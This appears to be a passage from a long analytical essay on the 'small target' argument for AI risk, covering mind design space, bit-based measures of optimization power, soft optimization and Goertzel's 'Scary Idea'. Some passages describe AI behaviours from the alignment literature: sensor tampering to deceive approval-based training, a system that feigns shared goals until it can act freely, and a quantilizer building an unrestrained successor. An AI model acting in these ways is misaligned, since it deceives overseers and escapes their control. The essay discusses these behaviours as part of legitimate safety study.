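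Replacing the 40 switches with 40 dials shows why this matters. If each dial is acceptable anywhere in the middle half of its range, about one combination of settings in 1.1 trillion is acceptable, compared with about one in 68 if each dial is acceptable across nine tenths of its range.

However, even a wide region can fill very little of a space. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* mentions the standard geometrical example, a ball inside a cube. In 40 dimensions, the largest ball that fits touches every face of the cube but fills only about three parts in 10^21 of its volume. So Grace could be right that the acceptable region is wide, and a point picked at random would still almost never land in it. But an AI that learns from human examples would land in the region if its learning error were smaller than the distance to the region's edge.

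Grace found it hard to describe a goal that is close enough to human values for training to produce it but would still be an absolute disaster. The game developer had reported the opposite, that it was hard to think of a flaw in friendliness that was not horrific. They were probably imagining different kinds of flaw, and neither person's difficulty is strong evidence about which kind training produces.

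The best reply to Grace is that learned goals may have large errors in a few unusual places. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, conceded that errors which are small everywhere do little harm. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and U′(x) the AI's estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks outcome a, because a has the highest estimate, while b is truly the best, then

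U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

If a learned goal scores every outcome within ε of its true value, the AI's choice is worse than the best one by at most 2ε. But a learned goal might be nearly perfect in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere. One example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If the AI is trained on people's approval, the training rewards this outcome as highly as a good one, and an AI searching for the highest-rated outcome may choose it.

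Jenner and Treutlein thought the face example missed this danger because a generator only has to produce more faces like the ones in its training data. An AI that does things no human can do has no such examples to copy. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for whatever a learned model scores highest, but the image that a face-recognising network scores as most face-like is not a face.

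This is a good reply to the claim that learning has made fragility harmless, but it depends on how people use what the AI has learned. People who want portraits don't have to search for the most face-like image, so they sample from a generator instead. Developers of language models do some of each, since they often train a model on human text and then train it to score well with a judge. Flaws are also harder to spot in values than in faces. Anyone can spot a missing nose, but people can miss what is wrong with a plan for a whole society.

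Grace herself allowed for a worse case, in which training accidentally produces a system that has a quite different goal and pretends to share ours until it is free to act. Its values could be arbitrarily far from the ones its makers intended, however good their examples were.

### Optimising less hard

Yudkowsky's essay on wishes also allows for a genie that doesn't need a complete morality. He listed three kinds of genie: those you can trust to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A badly worded wish does less damage when the genie is weak.

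The Outcome Pump can be strong or weak, depending on its settings, which Yudkowsky explained with a coin. If the pump resets time in 99% of cases when the coin lands heads and in 1% when it lands tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump therefore changes the odds of things that might have happened anyway. Suppose that, without it, firefighters were a thousand times as likely to carry your mother out as an exploding gas main was to throw her out. The explosion would become more likely than the rescue only if the settings favoured it by more than a thousand to one. With weaker settings, the same crude goal would usually lead to firefighters carrying her out.

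Researchers have developed this idea under the name "soft optimization", in which an AI is designed to stop short of finding the highest-scoring plan. One version, called a quantilizer, takes plans that people might ordinarily carry out, ranks them by an imperfect goal, and picks at random from the top few per cent. If one plan in a million is a disaster mistakenly ranked first, an AI that always takes the top plan chooses it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses it once in 10,000 times.

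This makes the target larger, because the goal only has to be right about most of the ordinary plans that it ranks highly, not about every possible plan. Designers don't have to rule out explosives in a rescue if almost none of the plans in the stock involve them. They can also set a stricter cut-off where tests show that the AI's goal is reliable.

The protection weakens as the AI picks from a smaller top fraction of plans. A quantilizer that picks only from the top millionth could choose the disaster every time, just like an ordinary maximiser. One that picks from the top tenth is safer but seldom does much better than a capable person, which is a serious limitation if the AI is meant to do things no human can. A quantilizer might also adopt a plan to build another AI without the same restraint. And its owners have a reason to tighten the cut-off, since doing so gives them better results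 as long as nothing goes wrong.

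## Measuring a hit on a small target in bits

In the example of 40 features, tolerating five errors made the target nearly 20 bits larger. Yudkowsky also used bits to measure the power of whatever hits a target. He set out the method in two blog posts, *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, September 2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, October 2008), and meant it to apply to any optimization process.

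He began with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms are vehicles, and most of the vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Even if you shuffled only the parts of the air conditioner, nearly every result would be a car without a working air conditioner. The Corolla isn't the best possible car, but its designers had to hit an extremely small target to make it.

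### The formula

The calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes by how well they serve the goals of the process. The other is a measure over those outcomes, which for a finite set can be a simple count. Optimization power is then

OP = −log₂(measure of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ measure of all outcomes).

Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches, which gives 1,024 possible settings, and its owner ranks them from best to worst. Only four settings are at least as good as the fourth best, so reaching it scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. The best setting scores 10 bits, the one halfway down the list scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of settings that are at least as good. Yudkowsky's example was a target of about one in a million, which takes 20 bits to hit.

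He didn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. Nobody can list every arrangement of 10^29 atoms, let alone rank them. He offered the formula as an ideal that practical methods could approximate.

### Random selection as the yardstick

The formula compares an outcome with what a random pick from the space would give, but the process that produced the outcome need not pick at random. A score of 8 bits means that a random pick would do as well once in 256 tries. Someone who has read the machine's manual might score 8 bits every time. If you set the switches by tossing ten coins, you would average about 1.4 bits.

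When Yudkowsky spoke to popular audiences, someone would often object that he sounded like a creationist, since creationists also point out that shaking a box of atoms would almost never produce a rabbit. He replied that creationists are right about the box but overlook natural selection, which preserves useful mutations for reasons other than chance and accumulates them over billions of years. This is why rabbits are common even though they are a tiny target in the space of arrangements of atoms.

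The same distinction applies to minds. If only one mind in 2^1000 is kind, as in the earlier example, making a kind one would take 1,000 bits of optimization power. That figure measures how far the builders would have to outperform chance. It doesn't show whether they will, or how they would divide their optimization power between making an AI capable and giving it good goals. The random draw in Yudkowsky's formula is therefore no evidence that he expected the first powerful AI to be drawn at random.

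### Surprise as evidence

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also described the score as a measure of surprise. If nothing is optimizing, the probability of a result scoring k bits or more is 2^−k, so a high score should surprise anyone who believes nothing is optimizing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, such a result is evidence for an optimizer. Suppose a person who wanted a good setting would reach one of the top four nine times in ten, while chance would do so once in 256. Finding the switches in one of those settings multiplies the odds that somebody chose it by 0.9 × 256, or about 230.

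The observer also has to know what the optimizer wants. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, and anyone could claim afterwards that some mind wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky's test was whether such a claim shortens the description of events. Specifying the wanted sequence takes 30 bits, which is no shorter than listing the tosses. "It wants heads" is shorter, but if a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't require a mind. He thought it useful to call something an optimizer when people can predict its results but not its steps, as with the driver heading for the airport.

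One commenter found a gap in the argument from surprise. The score covers every outcome at least as good as the actual one, but Bayes' rule uses the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky's inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. The correction is sound, so a score is evidence only when combined with some expectation about how strong optimizers are.

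### Power without intelligence

Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account. He would then have more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky also distinguished optimization power from intelligence. He used "optimization power" for the ability to shape the world, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Efficiency concerns the resources a system needs to get its results. Evolution had produced butterflies, which engineers still couldn't build, but he called it stupid by human standards because it had used a global ecosystem of millions of species and vastly more time. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes IBM's computer Deep Blue, which was extremely good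 at chess but could do nothing else.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense and recommended the economist's production function, which relates output to each input separately. Yudkowsky later admitted that the division was handwaving. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind may be much better designed.

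He thought optimization power was the concept that mattered for whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. A machine's actions could wipe out humanity even if people insisted it was "not really intelligent".

### Effort and difficulty

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, objected that the formula doesn't account for the number of trials. If trials aren't counted, the best method is usually exhaustive search. A program with no insight can score the full 10 bits by testing all 1,024 settings of the switches. Even someone who tries 256 random settings and keeps the best has a 63% chance of ending up with one of the top four.

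The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed the problem in *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012). He thought the definition was not fully rigorous, and asked what exactly a million random tries meant. But he disagreed with Tyler's complaint that the formula gives a brain-dead algorithm a perfect score, because the score depends on the outcome a system actually achieves. An AI that will be destroyed in a year scores zero if it is still working through its list of options when the year ends.

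Tyler largely accepted this, but pointed out that an exhaustive search gets a different score if it runs for ten years instead of ten minutes. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract. That resolves the inconsistency, but it also makes a score of 40 bits hard to interpret without knowing what resources the system had.

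Shane Legg raised a more serious objection. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a helpful structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if that structure is missing or misleading. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to the centre of a space. Adding dimensions makes the target a smaller fraction of the space but doesn't make the task harder.

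Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In one, neighbouring bits must always differ. Only two strings qualify, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. In the other, the string must be a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but this task is much harder to program.

Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy because a human immediately sees the rule that generates it. Producing it would be the harder task for someone who could only submit random strings to a black box and learn whether they passed. He wanted to separate the power of a process from the effort humans feel they are making. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but Deep Blue was still optimizing in every game. In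 *Optimization*, he told Legg that one should therefore compare Garry Kasparov, the world champion, with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers.

Legg wasn't satisfied, because Yudkowsky had proposed the formula as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and simple programs on modest hardware could get massive scores. Yudkowsky's reply made the definition consistent, but in it he also conceded that the number of bits doesn't measure difficulty. This matters for the small-target argument, because friendly minds could be rare without being hard to make. The alternating strings are about as rare as anything can be, and they are easy to make. Friendliness could be much harder, since nobody knows a short rule that generates it, but the difficulty would then come mainly from the missing rule rather than the size of the target.

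### Bits and stakes

Armstrong also complained that the formula ignores how good a solution is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits than the human one but is only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. A commenter replied that this mismatch is a property of the problem. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

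A small score can also go with enormous consequences. Yudkowsky imagined a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and whose current setting nobody knows. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit. One of his readers described an AI that would also score about one bit by the formula. Its only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss, so it vaporises the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked.

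The coin example makes it awkward to use bits as a measure of danger. The AI's preference ordering has only two ranks, so almost nothing it does to the rest of the universe changes its score. The score measures how well the AI achieves its own goals, but people would care mostly about what it did to things outside those goals.

### Choosing the baseline

So far every setting of the ten switches has counted equally. Suppose instead that the factory puts most switches in sensible positions, so that an untouched machine has a one in four chance of being in one of its four best settings. Reaching the fourth best now scores log₂(4) = 2 bits instead of 8, although the setting is the same.

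MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, made this dependence explicit by defining the score relative to a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A score of two bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of the outcomes it might lead to, so one lucky result doesn't make it look powerful.

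The thread under MacDermott's post has an example of what can go wrong without a sensible baseline. Suppose the laws of physics continue to hold in one possible outcome and break in different ways in a huge number of others. If every outcome counts equally, anything that prefers unbroken laws gets a very high score for doing nothing. Tyler had made a more practical version of this point in 2008, noting that search spaces often have no natural limit. Someone looking for a short program that reproduces the human genome might consider all programs smaller than one gigabyte, or all programs smaller than ten. The second choice adds about 72 billion bits to the same program's score, but probably makes no difference to the search.

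Some readers disliked having a baseline depend on someone's beliefs. One worried that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised, and so would never count anything as an optimizer. A reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner thinks the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Knowing in advance that the robot will succeed doesn't change the score, because the baseline is the room without the robot. One could even replace the owner's beliefs with an experiment that records what happens to the same messy room with and without the robot.

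That answer works well for robots and rooms. Another reader thought it left the main problem unsolved, because finding the right default means working out what makes some tasks harder than others. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the score can reflect that difference only if the baseline includes it.

Yudkowsky's definition leaves the choice of measure open. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he asked for a measure that describes the "unoptimized probabilities", which need not be equal. But when Legg pressed him, he warned that someone who replaces equal chances with another measure is bringing their own intelligence into the problem. That is true, and for some purposes it is what we want. A friendly mind might take thousands of bits to hit under a uniform measure over all trillion-bit programs, but far fewer under a measure over the AIs that developers would build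 if they gave no thought to friendliness. The second number is more useful to someone deciding how much to worry, and it can't be calculated from the first.

### Later definitions

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed dropping improbability as the test of optimization. Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even if disturbed on the way.

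Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and improves it in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards the right answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after that. Flint saw the same pattern in a team building a house, who will replace a wall if someone removes it overnight. Billiard balls don't recover this way, because moving one ball a few inches usually changes where they all come to rest.

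Flint's definition makes it possible to compare systems by the disturbances they can survive. A ball rolling into a valley counts as a weak optimizing system because it recovers from a push but not from a barrier in its path. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system stronger, although the ball ends up in the same place. Flint also asked whether a tiny change could give a system a different target. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change would give the ball and valley alone a different target.

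Flint's account captures whether the process aiming at a target corrects its errors along the way, which a count of bits leaves out. Such correction makes a small target much easier to hit. But Flint still needed the target set to be small compared with the set of starting points, and "small" again requires a measure.

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, also used bits, but to measure the length of a description. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), he proposed that to optimize a system is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe it under a chosen model. In information theory, an efficient code gives shorter descriptions to states that are more likely under the model, and a state with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe. If the model assigns a high probability to there being a house on a certain site, then turning a pile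 of lumber into a house there shortens the description.

The model has the same role as a goal. Suppose an agent assigns a utility u(x), a number for how much it values an outcome, to each of a finite set of outcomes. One can define a model in which

P(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over every outcome y, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The description length of x is then log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z is fixed, an agent that maximises its expected utility also minimises the expected description length. Wentworth could therefore interpret any such agent as trying to make the world look like a particular model.

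The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't give a usable scale of power, as MacDermott explained. If a finished house has a utility 3 higher than the lumber, building it saves 3 bits. Utilities have no natural unit, so one can double all of them without changing any of the agent's choices. Building the house then saves 6 bits, although only the notation has changed.

MacDermott also tried to build a score that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. The method is to subtract the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, then calculate the fraction of expected utility, under the default distribution, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the unit of utility no longer affects the score, but changing the worst outcome does. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best one supplies 10/19 of the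 total, so reaching it scores about 0.9 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening, reaching the best outcome scores about 1.6 bits.

Later in 2023, the same project stated its requirements for a measure formally and showed that no measure could meet them all. Going back to a bare ranking has its own problems. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers how to score an agent over a whole period rather than at one moment. A ranking doesn't specify how much better one state is than the next, so it gives no quantities to add up over the period. One can number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the bottom, but the post describes this as an unjustified hack.

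Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, wrote that the terminology of optimization had not settled. As of March 2026, its page *Defining optimization* said that there was no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and named finding one as a core research problem. The group accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizer, though a boring one. It finds a bottle of water harder to classify, because a cap confines water that could otherwise end up almost anywhere to a tiny part of that space, yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer.

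## The argument read as a random draw

Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power uses a random pick only as a yardstick. The random-draw reading uses it as a forecast. It treats the goals of the first powerful AI as a sample from mind design space, with a near-equal chance for every mind, so that

P(the AI is friendly) = number of friendly minds ÷ number of possible minds.

If an AI is a random draw from the space of possible minds, and one mind in 2^1000 is kind, the chance of a kind AI is also one in 2^1000. This doesn't depend on who builds the AI, what they want from it or how they test it.

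### Goertzel's reconstruction

The clearest statement of this reading comes from a critic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute and was still one of its advisers in 2010. That autumn, people influenced by the institute filled the comments under a post about OpenCog, and many of them told him that creating such an AI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone.

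Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to them at length, and IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of technology, republished the essay. His "Scary Idea" is the claim that anyone who develops advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for this claim anywhere. He therefore constructed one from discussions and online material, with four premises:

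1. A mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for ours.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it repeatedly improves itself and becomes massively more intelligent, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
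4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the premise about a random mind the most plausible, though he wasn't convinced of it. He thought enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from squashing others, but he was no surer of this than of its opposite.

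He disagreed much more with the rest. Human values seemed fairly robust to him because they have changed over time and already take several forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff would end well. He thought that would depend on features of the AI that researchers could identify by experimenting with early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, because he suspected that high intelligence on limited computing resources requires some unpredictability.

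Goertzel could readily grant the premise about a random mind, because it only describes what would happen if somebody drew one. The two premises about takeoffs are enough to reach the conclusion. The random-mind premise matters only as a reason to believe that a takeoff from an unproven design ends badly, and it is a reason only if the takeoff selects goals roughly at random. Goertzel supplied this assumption himself when he summed up the argument, describing the resulting AI as having an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't suit human values.

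Goertzel returned to his doubt about intelligence and goals in an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he called it a "stupid" goal to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, but admitted that his own working definition of intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, didn't exclude it. Muehlhauser replied that "stupid" in this sense wasn't the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them defined it. This is a good defence of the orthogonality thesis, but it shows only that the space of possible minds contains a mind with that goal.

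### The reply on LessWrong

Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) set off a long argument on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started. One commenter found his reconstruction completely in line with what they had been reading there. Another thought he had misstated the premise about fragile values. This commenter took the main worry to be that programmers would underestimate how complex human values are and settle for "hacky" solutions, rather than that roughly human values would drift.

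Someone suggested Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk as the nearest thing to the written argument Goertzel wanted, but a reader who went through its 44 pages found nothing much like that argument. Two years later, according to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser admitted to a different critic that the institute had not answered some mistaken complaints "in clear argumentative writing". Goertzel's complaint therefore seems fair. But if there was no agreed text, his version of the argument can't count as the institute's official one.

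Some defenders did reason from the size of the space. One argued that so few possible minds would care about a person that the chance of any particular AI doing so was "negligible at best". This was a reply to a commenter who held that very intelligent minds need empathy, because cooperation brings more benefit the longer it lasts. Others asked what people could offer a superintelligence, given how little *E. coli* bacteria can offer us. When someone brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a person who is better at everything can gain from trade, another commenter answered that the principle assumes you can't convert your trading partner into something more useful.

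That answer defeats the claim that trade guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show that the odds of kindness are negligible, because the AI might have some other reason to be kind, such as goals its builders gave it.

Another defender argued that the target is so small that anything short of a proof leaves practically no chance of a good outcome. But the designers of the first Toyota Corolla hit a tiny target in the space of arrangements of atoms without first proving a theorem. Whether AI developers can manage without a proof depends on whether they can safely test and correct what they build, which the size of the target doesn't determine.

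A third commenter doubted that Goertzel really believed researchers would unconsciously keep an AI within safe areas of mind space. Without that belief, the commenter argued, the premises about random minds and fragile values imply some version of the claim that takeoffs end badly. This argument assumes that builders either steer reliably or draw a mind at random. Builders who never considered friendliness might still achieve it one time in three, or one time in a million, depending on their methods.

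A commenter also tried to argue for caution without assuming a high probability of disaster. The commenter valued continued AI development at plus 1 if it goes well and minus a million if it ends in extinction. With a 1% chance of extinction, the expected value is about −9,999. Even someone who gives that whole estimate only a 1% chance of being right should expect about −99. Another reader compared this to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Even if this argument justifies caution, it doesn't support the words "highly likely" in the Scary Idea.

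### Antipredictions

Several features of the early texts encourage the random-draw reading. Yudkowsky's map shows humanity as a tiny dot in a huge sphere, and readers can easily take relative area to mean relative probability. His remark that a claim about all minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false treats each mind as one chance, like a ticket in a draw. In September 2008, he compared hoping to hit the small target without knowing how with expecting to win a lottery.

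Yudkowsky came closest to reading the argument as a random draw in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (December 2008), a post from his dispute with Hanson. An "antiprediction" is a claim that sounds startling but is close to what you would say if you spread your belief as evenly as possible over the answers (a maximum-entropy prior). It sounds startling because people pay too much attention to one small, familiar part of the possibilities.

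In Yudkowsky's first example, a reporter asked a man about his odds in a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, "either I win or I don't." The antiprediction is that he won't win. Yudkowsky's next example was television aliens, many of whom have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. These features take up a narrow part of the space of possible bodies, so he antipredicted that real aliens won't look human. He also antipredicted that they won't have a sense of humour. He said he was only predicting that a point in mind design space would lie outside the narrow region that contains humour, although this sounds to human ears like a very specific forecast.

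Replacing the alien with an AI and humour with friendliness gives the random-draw reading. Yudkowsky didn't make that substitution in the post, where his only example about AI concerned the speed of self-improvement. The post is good evidence that he sometimes inferred which minds we should expect to meet from the volume they occupy in mind design space, but it is only indirect evidence of how he reasoned about friendliness.

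One commenter disputed the example of humour, arguing that traits useful in many circumstances will be common and that humans probably have a good portion of them. Even rhyme, which may look like a human quirk, would help any creature remember a poem if one word in its memory brings up others that sound alike. Another reader replied that the problems humour solves probably have many other solutions, and that a mind with no social life would have little use for it. Both were now discussing what evolution tends to produce, which is much more informative about aliens than a count of possible minds.

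The comments also include a bet between Yudkowsky and a reader with the username Unknown, who predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without considering friendliness at all, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky took $10 from Unknown and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Ignoring complications such as interest, those terms favour Yudkowsky if the chance is below 1%. He was evidently very confident, but the bet was about AIs whose builders ignore friendliness, not about arbitrary minds.

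His example about speed shows how much an antiprediction depends on the choice of scale. He supposed that an AI starts on two-gigahertz processors and improves itself explosively. He thought it would probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations, which take less than a week, or more than 10^19, which take more than a century. The range between them "isn't all that wide a target" on a logarithmic scale from the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, to the age of the universe. He called this a naive version of the story.

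Here is how the probabilities come out if you spread belief evenly over that scale, and if you spread it evenly over seconds instead:

| Time taken | Even over powers of ten | Even over seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a week | 81% | 1 in 700 billion |
| A week to a century | 6% | 1 in 140 million |
| More than a century | 13% | almost 100% |

Both columns spread belief evenly over the same range of times, but they give nearly opposite forecasts. *Antiprediction*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, includes the scale in its definition. In its example, someone who is ignorant of a process's speed "on a logarithmic scale from nanoseconds to centuries" can therefore say that the process is very unlikely to take between one and three years.

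Yudkowsky also concluded that the takeoff would take less than a week, which went further than his antiprediction allowed. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, reopened the post for discussion, a commenter called DanielLC pointed out that the even spread supports only "less than a week or more than a century". Yudkowsky had dropped the second possibility because he argued that a faster AI would overtake any slow one, but as DanielLC saw, that claim needs some evidence of its own.

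### Equal chances of what?

The random-draw reading relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every case when you have no reason to favour any. The man in the lottery story applied it to two cases, winning and not winning, while Yudkowsky applied it to the possible combinations of balls. Yudkowsky was right, but only because he knew that the lottery machine mixes balls that are physically alike, so no combination has an advantage. Nobody has described a process that would make all possible minds equally likely in this way.

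Without one, the answer depends on how you divide the cases. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that there are only 1,024 possible programs and that they produce four kinds of behaviour. One kind is friendly, and a single program produces it. Each of the other three kinds comes from 341 programs. The chance of a friendly AI is then

- 1 in 2 if the cases are "friendly" and "unfriendly";
- 1 in 4 if the cases are kinds of behaviour;
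- 1 in 1,024 if the cases are programs.

Choosing programs as the cases because they are the most detailed description doesn't make them equally likely, just as all strings of letters aren't equally likely to appear in a newspaper. A reader of Yudkowsky's post on antipredictions similarly worried that drawing a space of minds with axes such as "humorous" and "non-humorous" doesn't show which combinations of atoms would work.

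A further difficulty is that the minds on Yampolskiy's infinite list cannot all have the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to exactly 1. If each mind had the same probability above zero, the total would pass 1 after a finite number of minds, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

One could instead calculate the friendly share of the first N minds on the list and find the value it approaches as N grows, but the result depends on the order of the list. In the usual order of the whole numbers, half are even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches one third. Reordering the minds could change the friendly share in the same way, provided there are infinitely many friendly minds and infinitely many unfriendly ones.

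Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits also avoids the problem, by making the set finite. Each program can then have an equal chance of being drawn, but about half of the programs within the limit are exactly a trillion bits long, because longer strings are more numerous. Nobody expects the first powerful AI to be as long as an arbitrary limit permits.

A third way is to give up equal chances. For example, you could give each program of n bits a probability of 1/4^n. There are 2^n such programs, so together they get 1/2^n, and the total over all lengths is 1. This weighting strongly favours short programs. It would probably also favour simple goals over human ones, which might support pessimism. But the pessimism would then depend on the assumption that AI development favours short programs, which needs evidence. One commenter in the thread on Goertzel's essay saw the need for some weighting,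 and wrote that mind design space may contain every combination of intelligence and empathy, but "some weird points are weighted much less heavily".

The word "random" helps hide the choice of weights. Strictly, a random process follows some probability distribution, so a loaded die is as random as a fair one. When a participant in the same thread worried about human values drifting in a random direction, another replied that this seemed to mean a uniform choice from all possible outcomes. That participant said such a choice would be undesirable, but added, "I don't think that's the choice we're looking at."

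In a later discussion, a forum commenter called it a pet peeve that people say "randomly" when they mean "uniformly at random". The discussion concerned an imaginary AI that writes out every possible text of 10,000 English words, discards those that don't make sense as a constitution, and imposes one of the rest on the world by a fair draw. Most people would dread the result. The commenter argued that the word "randomly" draws attention away from the sampling method, which is usually what people disagree about. For example, someone can dread that draw and still expect a competent assembly to write a decent constitution.

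### When ignorance is a good reason

The best defence of the random-draw reading treats it as a starting point. Someone who knows nothing about how a mind came to exist should spread their belief over a wide range of minds and give little of it to any narrow group, including the friendly ones. This is a sensible reply to someone who expects kindness without giving a reason, though it doesn't yield an exact probability, for the reasons above.

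Nesov and colleagues call that person's mistake "privileging the hypothesis", which means clinging to a few possibilities without evidence that favours them over the many others. A commenter in the thread on Goertzel's essay explained it with a detective who opens the phone book at random and accuses the man he finds there. When people object, he says he called the man, who has no alibi. But a huge number of people in the book have no alibi either. In the same way, a story about why a superintelligence might be kind is weak evidence if there are equally good stories for other goals.

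This defence works better for some outcomes than for others. One commenter wrote that expecting a superintelligence to pursue our specific values would be privileging the hypothesis. Another saw "a lot of wiggle room" between failing to pursue those values and ending the human race. Survival is a larger target than the best possible future, so a wide spread of belief doesn't obviously make survival improbable.

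The defence also no longer holds once you learn something about the process that bears on its result. Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, which gives you about a one in 14 million chance of winning. A newspaper then prints winning numbers that match your ticket. The newspaper misprints the result one time in a hundred, with every wrong combination equally likely, so the chance that you have won is now 99%. There are still millions of losing combinations, but they hardly affect your chance, because what the newspaper prints depends on the draw.

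For AI, the equivalent would be a fact that connects what builders produce with what is good for people. In 2008 nobody knew which methods would lead to a powerful AI, but people knew that humans would build it for some purpose, examine early versions and discard those that didn't do what they wanted. Giving every program an equal chance was therefore a poor description of what anyone believed. This knowledge alone didn't make friendliness likely, since a builder can want the wrong thing or fail to notice a flaw.

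Knowledge of the process can also be a reason for pessimism, as some of Goertzel's critics recognised. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter complained that Yudkowsky called disaster "the default case" without explaining what that meant. A defender took it to mean whatever will most probably happen unless someone prevents it, such as getting stung if you knock down a beehive without a protective suit. The defender argued that programmers are bad at predicting what complex programs will do, so untested parts of a program nearly always contain bugs. The defender concluded that a self-improving AI would probably have bugs in the parts meant to stop it from killing everyone. The first commenter replied that developers test their programs, and others answered that a test could itself be dangerous if the AI began improving itself during the test.

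## The argument read as a search

The defender who worried about bugs had moved from counting possible minds to describing how people write programs. On the search reading, the whole argument is about how people build minds, and the question is whether anything in their search favours friendly ones. Several of Yudkowsky's early passages describe such a search.

### Probing for things that work

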